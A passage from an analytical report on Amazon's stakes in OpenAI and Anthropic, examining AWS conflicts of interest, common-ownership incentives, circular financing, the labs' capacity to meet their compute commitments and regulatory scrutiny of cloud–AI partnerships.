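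AWS still gets OpenAI's products on worse terms than Azure, which generally receives new ones first. Microsoft got this advantage by negotiating cloud rights in a contract, not by owning shares in OpenAI.

### Which models AWS puts in front of customers

Bedrock Managed Agents, an agent service that AWS launched in April, is the clearest documented case of AWS offering one lab something it does not offer the other. AWS built it with OpenAI, and Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was offering it exclusively with Amazon. When the interviewer asked whether AWS would make a similar service for other labs' models, Garman said that it was focused on OpenAI "right now" and that "the fullness of time is a long time". Customers can build agents with Claude on AgentCore, which also underlies the new service, but they have to put more of the pieces together themselves.

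This could put Claude at a disadvantage with customers who want a ready-made agent. But such arrangements are common when two companies develop a product together, and Anthropic has had its own special position as AWS's primary training partner. It's hard to call the arrangement unfair without knowing whether Anthropic asked for a similar service and was refused.

Anthropic has also had complaints about Bedrock. 張 reports that it was unhappy with how slowly Bedrock's engineers added new Claude features, while Amazon's engineers were frustrated that they could not customise Claude more deeply. Such delays can push customers to another cloud or to Anthropic's own service. They would be favouritism only if AWS prioritised another company's features, and 張 does not report that it did.

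Model routing, in which software decides which model answers each request, could create a less visible conflict. Garman expects customers to use one model for planning, another for reasoning and a cheaper one for simple jobs such as completing code, according to FomoDaily, which cites TechCrunch. A customer who picks Claude by name knows what they are buying, but if AWS's router picks the model, AWS also decides which company gets paid.

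AWS earns different amounts from different models. 張 reports that when AWS sells Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and then gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude and the computing costs $40. Amazon and Anthropic each get $30. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic also gives it an interest in Anthropic's $30, worth at most about $4.40. If the customer spent the same $100 on Amazon's own Nova models at the same computing cost, Amazon would keep all $60.

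So for a single sale, the commission matters much more than the shares, and Amazon would be most tempted to send work to its own Nova models. Whether it would earn more from Claude or from OpenAI's models depends on OpenAI's revenue share, which is confidential. Nobody has published evidence that AWS ranks models or routes tasks according to its own profit. Customers could test for this by sending the same tasks directly to several models and comparing the price and quality with those of the model AWS's router chose.

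### Amazon's own products

Nova's weakness limits the problem for now, because a router that sent difficult work to a poor model would soon annoy customers. But Stan reported that DeSantis is relying on Amazon's custom chips and proprietary data to catch up. If he succeeds, Amazon will have a credible model to favour, and Garman's promise will be harder to keep.

Amazon already competes with the labs in applications. In April AWS introduced Quick, a workplace assistant with free and paid versions, open to people who are not AWS customers. Quick competes for some of the same office work as ChatGPT and Claude. Amazon also makes coding tools that compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and with OpenAI's Codex, which AWS now sells. Garman told Fortune (2026) that companies other than Amazon would build the vast majority of successful AI applications, but that AWS could build "a handful" of its own.

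In consumer products, Amazon both buys from the labs and competes with them. OpenAI agreed to make customised models for Amazon's applications, and Zinner notes that Amazon, like Google and Microsoft, buys Anthropic's models for its own use or products. A better Alexa built on their models would earn the labs money, but it might give people less reason to open ChatGPT or Claude.

Shopping agents may produce the sharpest conflict. An agent from OpenAI or Anthropic that buys things for people is far more useful if it works on Amazon's site. But Amazon has good reasons to block or restrict such an agent, because it has its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements in its search results. Jassy's belief that both labs will succeed does not remove that conflict, since a lab could succeed with an agent that chooses the cheapest kettle without looking at any advertisements, which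 could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue.

### What owning parts of two rivals does to competition

Economists worry about common ownership because it can weaken an owner's interest in competition. If OpenAI cuts its prices and takes $1 of profit from Anthropic, an investor who owns only OpenAI shares benefits. Amazon owns roughly 5.9 percent of OpenAI and 14.6 percent of Anthropic, so it gains about 6 cents and loses about 15. Amazon would be better off if OpenAI competed less aggressively.

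This matters only if Amazon can influence what OpenAI does. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to measure the effect in 2000. They assumed that managers try to please their shareholders, and listen most to those with the most control. The weight that a firm gives to each dollar of its rival's profit is then:

weight = Σ (control of the firm × share of the rival's profit) ÷ Σ (control of the firm × share of the firm's own profit)

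Σ means doing the calculation for every shareholder and adding up the results. With a weight of 0, the firm ignores its rival's profit, and with a weight of 1, it values that profit as much as its own, as if the two had merged.

The formula multiplies each shareholder's holdings by its control, so a shareholder with no control adds nothing to the top or bottom of the fraction, however many shares it owns. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

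| Firm making the decision | Amazon's control | Amazon's share of the rival's profit | Amazon's contribution to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 5.9% of OpenAI | 0 |
| OpenAI, if the foundation has all the control | 0 | 14.6% of Anthropic | 0 |
| OpenAI, if control matches share ownership | 5.9% | 14.6% of Anthropic | 0.0086 |

Calculating a weight for the last row requires more assumptions. Suppose two other shareholders each own 25 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and the rest are too small to matter. The denominator is then 0.059² + 0.25² + 0.25², or about 0.128, and the weight is 0.0086 ÷ 0.128, or about 0.07. OpenAI would value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about 7 cents. The effect is small, and the assumption behind it probably overstates Amazon's control.

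Other investors also own parts of both labs. Shopifreaks noted that at least a dozen investors in Anthropic's February funding round, including Microsoft, had also backed OpenAI. A full calculation would need to include all of them, and any with real influence over a lab would matter more than Amazon does. Economists also disagree about whether managers behave as the formula assumes.

The formula covers the labs' decisions, but Amazon's shares also directly affect its incentives when it makes its own decisions about chips, prices and products, whether or not the shares carry votes. Suppose Amazon has one spare block of chips, and either lab would earn an extra $1 billion of profit by using it. Amazon's share of that profit would be $146 million if Anthropic got the chips and $59 million if OpenAI did. OpenAI would have to pay $87 million more than Anthropic for the chips to make Amazon indifferent,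 ignoring taxes and any effect on share prices.

By this calculation, Amazon should slightly favour Anthropic. But OpenAI's larger cloud commitment gives Amazon a reason to keep OpenAI happy, and Amazon could lose a lot of future business if either lab caught it cheating. These incentives don't guarantee fairness, but they make a consistent campaign against either lab unlikely to benefit Amazon.

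### Influence that does not need votes

Amazon can put pressure on Anthropic without voting as a shareholder, because Anthropic depends on it for computing capacity, money and sales. Cloud companies' marketplaces produced 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's share is smaller because that figure covers several clouds, but losing even one of them would hurt Anthropic.

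Amazon's remaining financing makes Anthropic more dependent on Amazon. Zinner reports that each $5 billion step of the remaining $15 billion depends on computing-capacity milestones. If an AWS data centre opened late, Anthropic could be short of both chips and money. Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, which Anthropic has more control over. Amazon has much less of this power over OpenAI because it has already paid the full $50 billion.

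Another clause lets Amazon recover $6.2 billion by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements, but Amazon would have little reason to use it unless Anthropic's value collapsed. The money is owed on old interest-free notes that Amazon still holds, and the clause applies when they fall due. If Amazon waived its ownership limit, the same notes could instead become shares worth about $128 billion at the listing price.

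The cloud companies have a broader influence through their prices. Patience argued on the day of Anthropic's listing that they have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs, and therefore over prices for everyone who builds on Claude. Anthropic's contracts presumably limit how much Amazon can raise prices on existing purchases, but Anthropic is more exposed to price increases when it needs extra capacity quickly, as it did in 2026.

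### How the labs protect themselves

Neither lab relies on Amazon alone. By Sean's count, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, so Amazon's share of these three commitments is about 40 percent. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's Trainium chips and those made by Google, Nvidia and AMD. This lets Anthropic send some of its work elsewhere if AWS becomes slow or expensive.

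OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure and has large agreements with Oracle and Nvidia. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had a deal with Google Cloud before Microsoft loosened their contract in April. Even the agent service OpenAI built with AWS will run on a mix of Trainium and other chips, although Garman expects Trainium's share to grow.

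Anthropic has gone further and started arranging its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was also in early talks to lease up to one gigawatt from a developer mostly owned by the investment firm Apollo, and described the talks as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud providers.

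These alternatives give Amazon a reason to treat Anthropic fairly, but Anthropic could not leave AWS quickly. It must pay AWS the minimum even if it uses less. By contrast, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice after their initial terms end in early 2027. Google and Microsoft have much the same conflict of interest as Amazon, since both invest in Anthropic and sell competing AI products.

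Smaller suppliers have fewer conflicts of interest but are riskier. Anthropic was concerned that some of its data-centre operators have short track records, according to Сизов. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with one smaller provider, Lambda, which missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found.

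## Whether Amazon is financing its own cloud sales

Amazon has agreed to invest up to $83 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two labs have promised to spend $248 billion with AWS. Critics call such arrangements circular financing. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier's own money funds part of its sales growth.

### The critics' argument

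Investors first made this argument mainly against Nvidia. In 2025 the short seller Jim Chanos objected that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. That November, Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote that suppliers were funding almost all of the AI industry's customers.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon, and Sorkin raised it when he interviewed Jassy in February. Insider Monkey's *Amazon Is Both Landlord And Shareholder In Anthropic’s Giant Cloud Bet* compares Amazon to a landlord that owns part of its tenant. Zinner points out that some of the companies Anthropic pays for computing are also its shareholders and lenders.

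The accounting makes the problem harder to see, because Amazon records an investment as an asset, not an expense. Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on AWS. At AWS's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, about 39%, Amazon would report $10 billion of sales and $3.9 billion of operating profit. It would have its $10 billion back, and it would own the shares in return for computing that cost it $6.1 billion to provide. If the shares later became worthless, Amazon would have lost $6.1 billion on a deal it had first reported as profitable.

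Amazon discloses its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, but critics worry that investors may treat AWS's growth as proof of demand for AI when some of the revenue originally came from Amazon.

Defenders of the deals reply that the cloud contracts are much larger than Amazon's investments, and that the labs also have paying businesses and consumers as customers. Both claims are true, but they don't fully settle whether Amazon is financing its own sales, because the labs have also promised money to many other suppliers.

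### The investments against the contracts

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment so far | $50 billion | $18 billion | $68 billion |
| Maximum investment | $50 billion | $33 billion | $83 billion |
| Cloud commitments to AWS | $138 billion | $110 billion | $248 billion |
| Average commitment per year | $18 billion | $11 billion | $29 billion |
| Share of AWS's $184 billion annual run rate | 10% | 6% | 16% |
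| Share of AWS's $578 billion backlog, at most | 24% | 19% | 43% |

Amazon's maximum investment in OpenAI and Anthropic is about a third of what the two labs have promised to spend on AWS. Even if they spent all of Amazon's money on AWS, they would have to find the other two-thirds elsewhere.

But Amazon pays long before the labs do. OpenAI had received all $50 billion by the end of July 2026, enough to cover its average AWS bill for almost three years. The money could last longer, since OpenAI's use of Trainium is not due to ramp up until 2027. The $10 billion that Anthropic received in 2026 would cover its minimum payments for only about 11 months. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for OpenAI and for the next few years.

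The annual run rate in the table is AWS's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The labs' average commitments equal 16 percent of it, which would make them important to AWS but not dominant. However, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue rose 39.3 percent from a year earlier, which added about $52 billion to the annual run rate, and the labs' average commitments equal more than half of that increase.

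The labs did not necessarily produce half of the growth. Anthropic was already a large customer a year earlier, and OpenAI had barely begun to use its larger contract. Amazon does not publish how much either lab spends. If AWS grows 40 percent in each of the next two years, as Jassy expects, $29 billion would be only 8 percent of its run rate, though the labs should be spending more than their average by then.

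The backlog is contracted revenue that AWS has not yet earned. The published contracts make up at most the 43 percent of it shown in the table. OpenAI began using AWS under its first contract in November 2025, and Anthropic's minimum started in May 2026, so AWS has already earned some of the $248 billion. The backlog may also exclude parts of the contracts, such as capacity that a lab can still decline. On the other hand, Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter, without giving a value.

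Jassy described the backlog as diversified on the October earnings call, according to a Chinese translation in 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is hard to reconcile with two customers making up as much as two-fifths of it. His description fits the backlog's recent growth better. Chen (2026), in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, reported that the backlog stood at $496 billion at the end of June. It grew by $82 billion over the summer, after both labs had signed their largest contracts. Unless Amazon added those contracts in stages, most of the new orders came from other customers or from OpenAI's new agreement.

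Nobody can trace which dollars a lab uses to pay AWS, because the lab mixes Amazon's money with money from customers and other investors. A more useful question is whether each lab could pay AWS without Amazon's help.

### Anthropic's ability to pay

Anthropic could very probably pay for Amazon's cloud services without Amazon's investment. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion. Amazon supplied $18 billion of the money raised, or about 13 percent. Anthropic could have returned all of Amazon's money and still had more than $110 billion. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was also positive, at $3.9 billion.

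Underwriters sold extra shares after Anthropic's initial $81.3 billion offering. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's own proceeds from the listing at $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Those proceeds and the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September add up to about $250 billion, more than twice its total minimum commitment to AWS.

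But AWS is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of this is for computing. A rough test is whether Anthropic could pay the $451.6 billion if its revenue stopped growing today:

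- It starts with about $250 billion.
- At its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion, revenue over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030 would be $288 billion.
- Costs other than computing, at their third-quarter level of about $7.7 billion, would take $130 billion of that.
- Anthropic would have about $408 billion for computing, or 90 percent of what it has promised.

Anthropic could therefore meet most of its commitments until 2030 with no growth and no new investors, though it would use up its cash. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $140 billion short. The calculation ignores tax, interest and any computing the company buys beyond its commitments.

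Anthropic's revenue could fall because its customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

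Sean calculated that computing costs also rose faster than sales in the third quarter, by about 77 percent compared with 47 percent. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice. Zinner reports a much better longer trend, with spending on computing and infrastructure falling from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later.

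Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its capacity around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. That should make a default less likely, although Anthropic has since signed most of its AWS commitment and substantial other commitments.

### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI depends more on its investors. Its third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its adjusted operating loss was larger than its revenue, at $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Including share-based pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

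| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Funds at the end of September | $131.9 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Average AWS commitment as a share of revenue | 16% | 45% |
| All computing commitments until the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | about $750 billion (estimate) |

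The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat smaller than it is because, as Dina notes, Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The gap in losses is too large for this accounting difference to explain.

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue could cover its AWS bill, but not all the computing it has promised to buy. Revenue was running at $40 billion a year, and the AWS bill averages $18 billion a year. But OpenAI has promised to buy an estimated $750 billion of computing through 2030, Radar Digital reported. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in $170 billion by then. Together with the $130 billion it already has, that makes $300 billion, or 40 percent of what it has promised to spend, before paying its employees.

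OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue to reach $105 billion in 2027. Even if it met that forecast and then earned the same amount every year until 2030, it would still be about $190 billion short, again before other costs. To close the gap, it needs faster growth than in this scenario, new investors, or suppliers that agree to wait. The $750 billion is less certain than Anthropic's figure, because OpenAI has not published its contracts. Some of the total may be optional or already spent.

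OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and had hardly changed by the end of November. According to Radar Digital, the Wall Street Journal found that this was nearly 20 percent below the company's expectations for the quarter. But OpenAI's forecasts deserve some caution. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

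Amazon's money matters much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Amazon provided about 41 percent of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in the funding round Amazon joined in February. Its $50 billion equals more than a third of the money OpenAI had at the end of September. Without it, OpenAI would have had about $80 billion, which would last less than two years at the rate OpenAI expects to use cash in 2026, $45 billion a year.

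OpenAI might have raised the money from other investors. In its latest round it has collected $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, well above the $852 billion at which Amazon invested. But it has cut its target for the round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and is still struggling to complete it. Investors who hesitate at $1.25 trillion might have invested at the lower valuation, so this difficulty is only moderate evidence that OpenAI needed Amazon.

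The accusation of circular financing therefore fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue from customers could cover its AWS bill, but not yet all of its bills, and Amazon's investment helps fill the gap.

### If one lab cut its orders

Anthropic owes AWS a minimum of $110 billion even if it wants less computing, so that part of the backlog would be at risk only if Anthropic could not pay or Amazon broke the contract. OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public. If OpenAI halved both its AWS contracts, the backlog would fall by up to $69 billion, or 12 percent. AWS would still have more than $500 billion of orders, but it would lose revenue it had already begun to build for.

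Amazon could probably rent the unused chips to someone else, at least at first. In July Jassy told investors that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). 鲍 reports that by October short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium for use outside AWS from the end of 2027, which could bring new buyers.

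The effect on AWS would depend on why OpenAI cut its orders. If customers had moved to Claude, Anthropic would need more computing and could take over much of OpenAI's Trainium capacity. If businesses were spending less on AI overall, Anthropic would be cutting back too, and AWS would have to find buyers for chips that few other large customers use. Jassy's evidence of shortages comes from a period when both labs were buying heavily, so it is a weak guide to prices after one of them stops.

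Amazon's shares in the lab would probably fall at the same time. If Anthropic's share price halved from its first-day close, Amazon's stake would lose about $94 billion, more than Amazon's total operating income of $80 billion in 2025 (Amazon 2026). Most of that loss would be paper profit, since Amazon has paid only $18 billion. Amazon could lose much more of its own cash on OpenAI. If OpenAI's shares fell to half the price Amazon paid, it would lose $25 billion.

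### Amazon's own cash

Amazon has to build data centres before the labs pay to use them. It spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned $200 billion for 2026. In July it raised the plan to about $220 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, as ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reported. The total includes robots and satellites, but AWS accounts for most of it. Amazon expects to spend considerably more in 2027.

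Its existing businesses no longer produce enough cash to pay for this:

| Period | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $38.2 billion |
| 2025 | $11.2 billion |
| 12 months to September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash that Amazon's businesses bring in, minus what the company spends on property and equipment. The businesses brought in $168.3 billion over the latest 12 months, 29 percent more than a year earlier, but spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

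Free cash flow also leaves out the $50 billion Amazon paid for shares in OpenAI and the $10 billion it paid for shares in Anthropic during those 12 months. Including these payments brings the shortfall to about $102 billion, which Amazon had to cover by drawing on its reserves, borrowing or selling other assets.

Amazon can afford a gap of this size for a while. Its operating margin of 13.9 percent in the third quarter was the highest in its history, and AWS alone earned $17.8 billion. But profit looks better than cash flow during a building boom, because Amazon pays for a chip up front and spreads the expense over the years it expects to use it. Much of that expense will reduce later profits.

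Jassy told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon could fund the plan. He said customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and that AWS could have more than $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. But Amazon's shares fell after the results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

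The buildings and chips are a larger financial risk to Amazon than its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is more than three times what it has invested in the two labs to date. Amazon has not said how much of that spending is for the labs.

### The comparison with telecoms in 2000

Supplier financing ended badly for the makers of telecoms equipment around 2000. Many of them had lent young phone and internet companies the money to buy their equipment. In 1998 Lucent, a large American manufacturer, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of these companies, Winstar. Lucent later refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. American courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report more revenue. They ordered Lucent to return $188 million.

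Amazon's position resembles Lucent's in one important way. It has put cash into a few fast-growing customers and is building on the assumption that they will keep growing. Lucent's sales also looked like strong demand until its customers could no longer raise money. The closest current parallel is OpenAI's difficulty in completing its latest funding round.

The comparison fails because Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in a single quarter, mostly from customers with no connection to Amazon. No public evidence suggests that Amazon has pressured either lab to buy capacity it did not need, and Anthropic was short of capacity for most of 2026.

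Lucent sold equipment and could record the revenue on delivery, whether or not Winstar had any use for it. AWS generally earns revenue as it provides computing, so it cannot bring forward years of sales in the same way. If a lab fails, Amazon also keeps the chips and can rent them to others. But chips lose value much faster than the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid around 2000, many of which were still useful a decade later, so Amazon would have only a few years to find new customers.

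## Whether a few cloud companies control the funding of frontier AI

Amazon is one of several large technology companies that own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Three days after Amazon announced its OpenAI investment, Siegler added up these stakes and argued that big technology companies increasingly own the leading AI labs. He wrote that none of them held a controlling position, "undoubtedly only because that would actually raise red flags".

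People who say a company controls a lab may mean that it supplies the lab's money, supplies its computing, or holds the votes that choose its directors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a lot of power over the labs' computing, less over their money, and very little through votes.

### Who owns what

Siegler estimated the stakes in March 2026, assuming that every investor in OpenAI's latest round paid in full. The figure for Amazon's share of Anthropic is his total minus the other three stakes.

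| Owner | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23% | 1.3% |
| SoftBank | 13% | – |
| Amazon | 6% | about 20% |
| Google | – | 13% |
| Nvidia | 4% | 2.6% |
| Total | 46% | about 37% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Without SoftBank, which does not run one of the large clouds, the OpenAI total falls to 33 percent. The three hyperscalers alone owned about 29 percent of OpenAI and 34 percent of Anthropic.

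Siegler warned that his numbers weren't perfect, but they are roughly right. Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI before the round. The new money raised OpenAI's value from $730 billion to $852 billion, so if Microsoft bought no new shares, its stake would shrink to 27 × 730 ÷ 852, or about 23 percent.

Anthropic's final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent after the November listing. Siegler's figure for Amazon is higher because he counted its convertible notes. If Amazon could convert them all, it would own 23.6 percent and Google's share would fall to about 12 percent, for a combined stake of about 36 percent.

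Google and Amazon have both agreed to limits on their stakes in Anthropic. Google's contract caps its stake at 15 percent, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), and Amazon can convert notes only while it owns no more than 12 percent. These limits fit Siegler's suspicion that the investors want to stay below the level that would attract regulators. But they also suit Anthropic, which has its own reasons not to want a large technology company to own it.

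### How much of each funding round they paid for

The stakes reflect investments made years apart at very different prices, so the individual funding rounds are a better guide to who is paying for frontier AI now.

| Fundraising in 2026 | Total | Amounts from the hyperscalers and Nvidia | Hyperscalers' share | Share including Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as announced in February | $110 billion | Amazon $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion | 45% | 73% |
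| OpenAI, final total | $122 billion | The same, plus less than $9 billion from Microsoft | 41% to 48% | 66% to 73% |
| Anthropic's Series G, February | $30 billion | Microsoft up to $5 billion, Nvidia up to $10 billion | up to 17% | up to 50% |
| Anthropic's separate deals, April | $15 billion | Google $10 billion, Amazon $5 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Series H, May | $65 billion | Google probably $10 billion, Amazon $5 billion | 23% | 23% |
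| Anthropic's listing, November | about $118 billion | Google $10 billion, Nvidia $10 billion, Microsoft less than $6 billion | 9% to 14% | 17% to 22% |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the final size of the OpenAI round as $122 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of that, or 90 percent, though The Information noted at the time that much of the cash would come later.

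Microsoft also took part, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round*, which does not give an amount. Investors other than the largest three supplied only $12 billion, and more than $3 billion of that came from individuals who invested through banks. Microsoft therefore invested less than $9 billion, and probably much less, because the rest of the $12 billion also includes money from more than a dozen funds.

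The Series G figures are less certain. In late 2025, Microsoft had promised Anthropic $5 billion and Nvidia had promised $10 billion. Siegler credits those promises with getting the round started, but he does not say how much of the $30 billion they made up.

In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Series H included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon. It did not say who committed the other $10 billion, but it was almost certainly Google. Lichtenberg puts Google's total investment before the listing at about $23 billion. Google had invested about $2.6 billion by January 2025 and added $10 billion in April 2026, which leaves roughly $10 billion, about the same as the unattributed amount.

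When Anthropic went public, seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of its nonvoting shares in a private sale. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, Technopolis News reported. Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the remaining $6 billion. The total in the table adds this sale to the $91.6 billion Anthropic received from the public offering.

Together, the two labs raised about $350 billion in these rounds, and the three hyperscalers supplied between 26 and 31 percent of it. Including Nvidia raises the share to between 37 and 46 percent, and adding SoftBank brings it to about half. Siegler's argument is therefore strongest for OpenAI, which got nine-tenths of its largest round from three companies, and much weaker for Anthropic, which raised most of its money in 2026 from investment funds and the public.

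### Who supplies the computing

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $276 billion, roughly a third of the $800 billion of computing commitments that Mowshowitz counted. The rest goes to SpaceX, data centres that Anthropic leases for itself, and smaller providers.

The total value of OpenAI's infrastructure deals is harder to establish. Press estimates put its 2025 deals at about $1 trillion, and it added $100 billion with AWS in 2026. Its contracts with Microsoft and Amazon are worth $388 billion, or about 35 percent of the total if the press estimates included the Microsoft Azure contract.

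The hyperscalers supply about a third of each lab's computing when measured by spending, similar to the three companies' combined share of the labs' equity. They look more important to Anthropic when measured by electric power. Its May announcement listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, and mentioned chips in two SpaceX data centres without giving their capacity. The hyperscalers' share looks larger by power partly because Amazon's five gigawatts is a maximum, whereas the dollar figures are minimums.

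Nvidia's importance also depends on whether it is measured by ownership or by chip supply. It owns only about 4 percent of OpenAI, but its chips make up most of the capacity that OpenAI committed to around the time of the February round. Anthropic has more alternatives to Nvidia because it also runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips.

A lab can replace an investor much faster than it can replace a data centre. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, only three months after its previous round, but it was short of computing capacity for much of 2026 despite having plenty of cash. The large cloud companies' strongest hold on the labs therefore comes from supplying computing capacity, and they would keep that hold even if they sold all their shares in the labs.

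The cloud companies also control the marketplaces that bring in more than two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", Lichtenberg reports. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties.

### Votes and other rights

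The cloud companies have little formal control over either lab. Their Anthropic shares carry almost no votes. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so Microsoft cannot choose the directors even though it owns 23 percent of the company.

Investors can have influence without votes. Amazon's 2023 and 2024 investments gave it the right to be consulted and to advise on significant Anthropic business issues, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Anthropic also had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control, such as a takeover bid from another cloud company, early enough for Amazon to make a counteroffer.

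These rights gave Amazon information and a chance to object, but not a veto. They date from before the listing, and Anthropic may have changed them since. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, so they can now block a takeover by any bidder.

### What the US regulator found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

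The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, some rights to share in the labs' revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The deals required the labs to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which staff called "circular spending". The deals also left open the possibility that a cloud company might buy its partner outright.

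The staff identified three possible harms to watch for:

- A cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing, and the partnerships might make skilled engineers harder for those developers to hire.
- Contracts and technical barriers might make it costly for a lab to change suppliers.
- Cloud companies might use confidential information from a lab to build competing products.

The report did not find that any company had broken the law, and it states that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis. The information from the companies went only up to September 2024, and staff combined or anonymised some of it to protect trade secrets. The report is therefore better evidence of what the contracts contained than of how they affected competition.

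FTC commissioners disagreed about how much the agency's study of AI partnerships showed. The FTC quoted Lina Khan, then its chair, as saying the study showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts about the partnerships but not the list of possible harms. He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the list or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

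But Ferguson wrote that the FTC had to make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* went further in criticizing the report, calling it a "nothing-burger" without a single disturbing finding.

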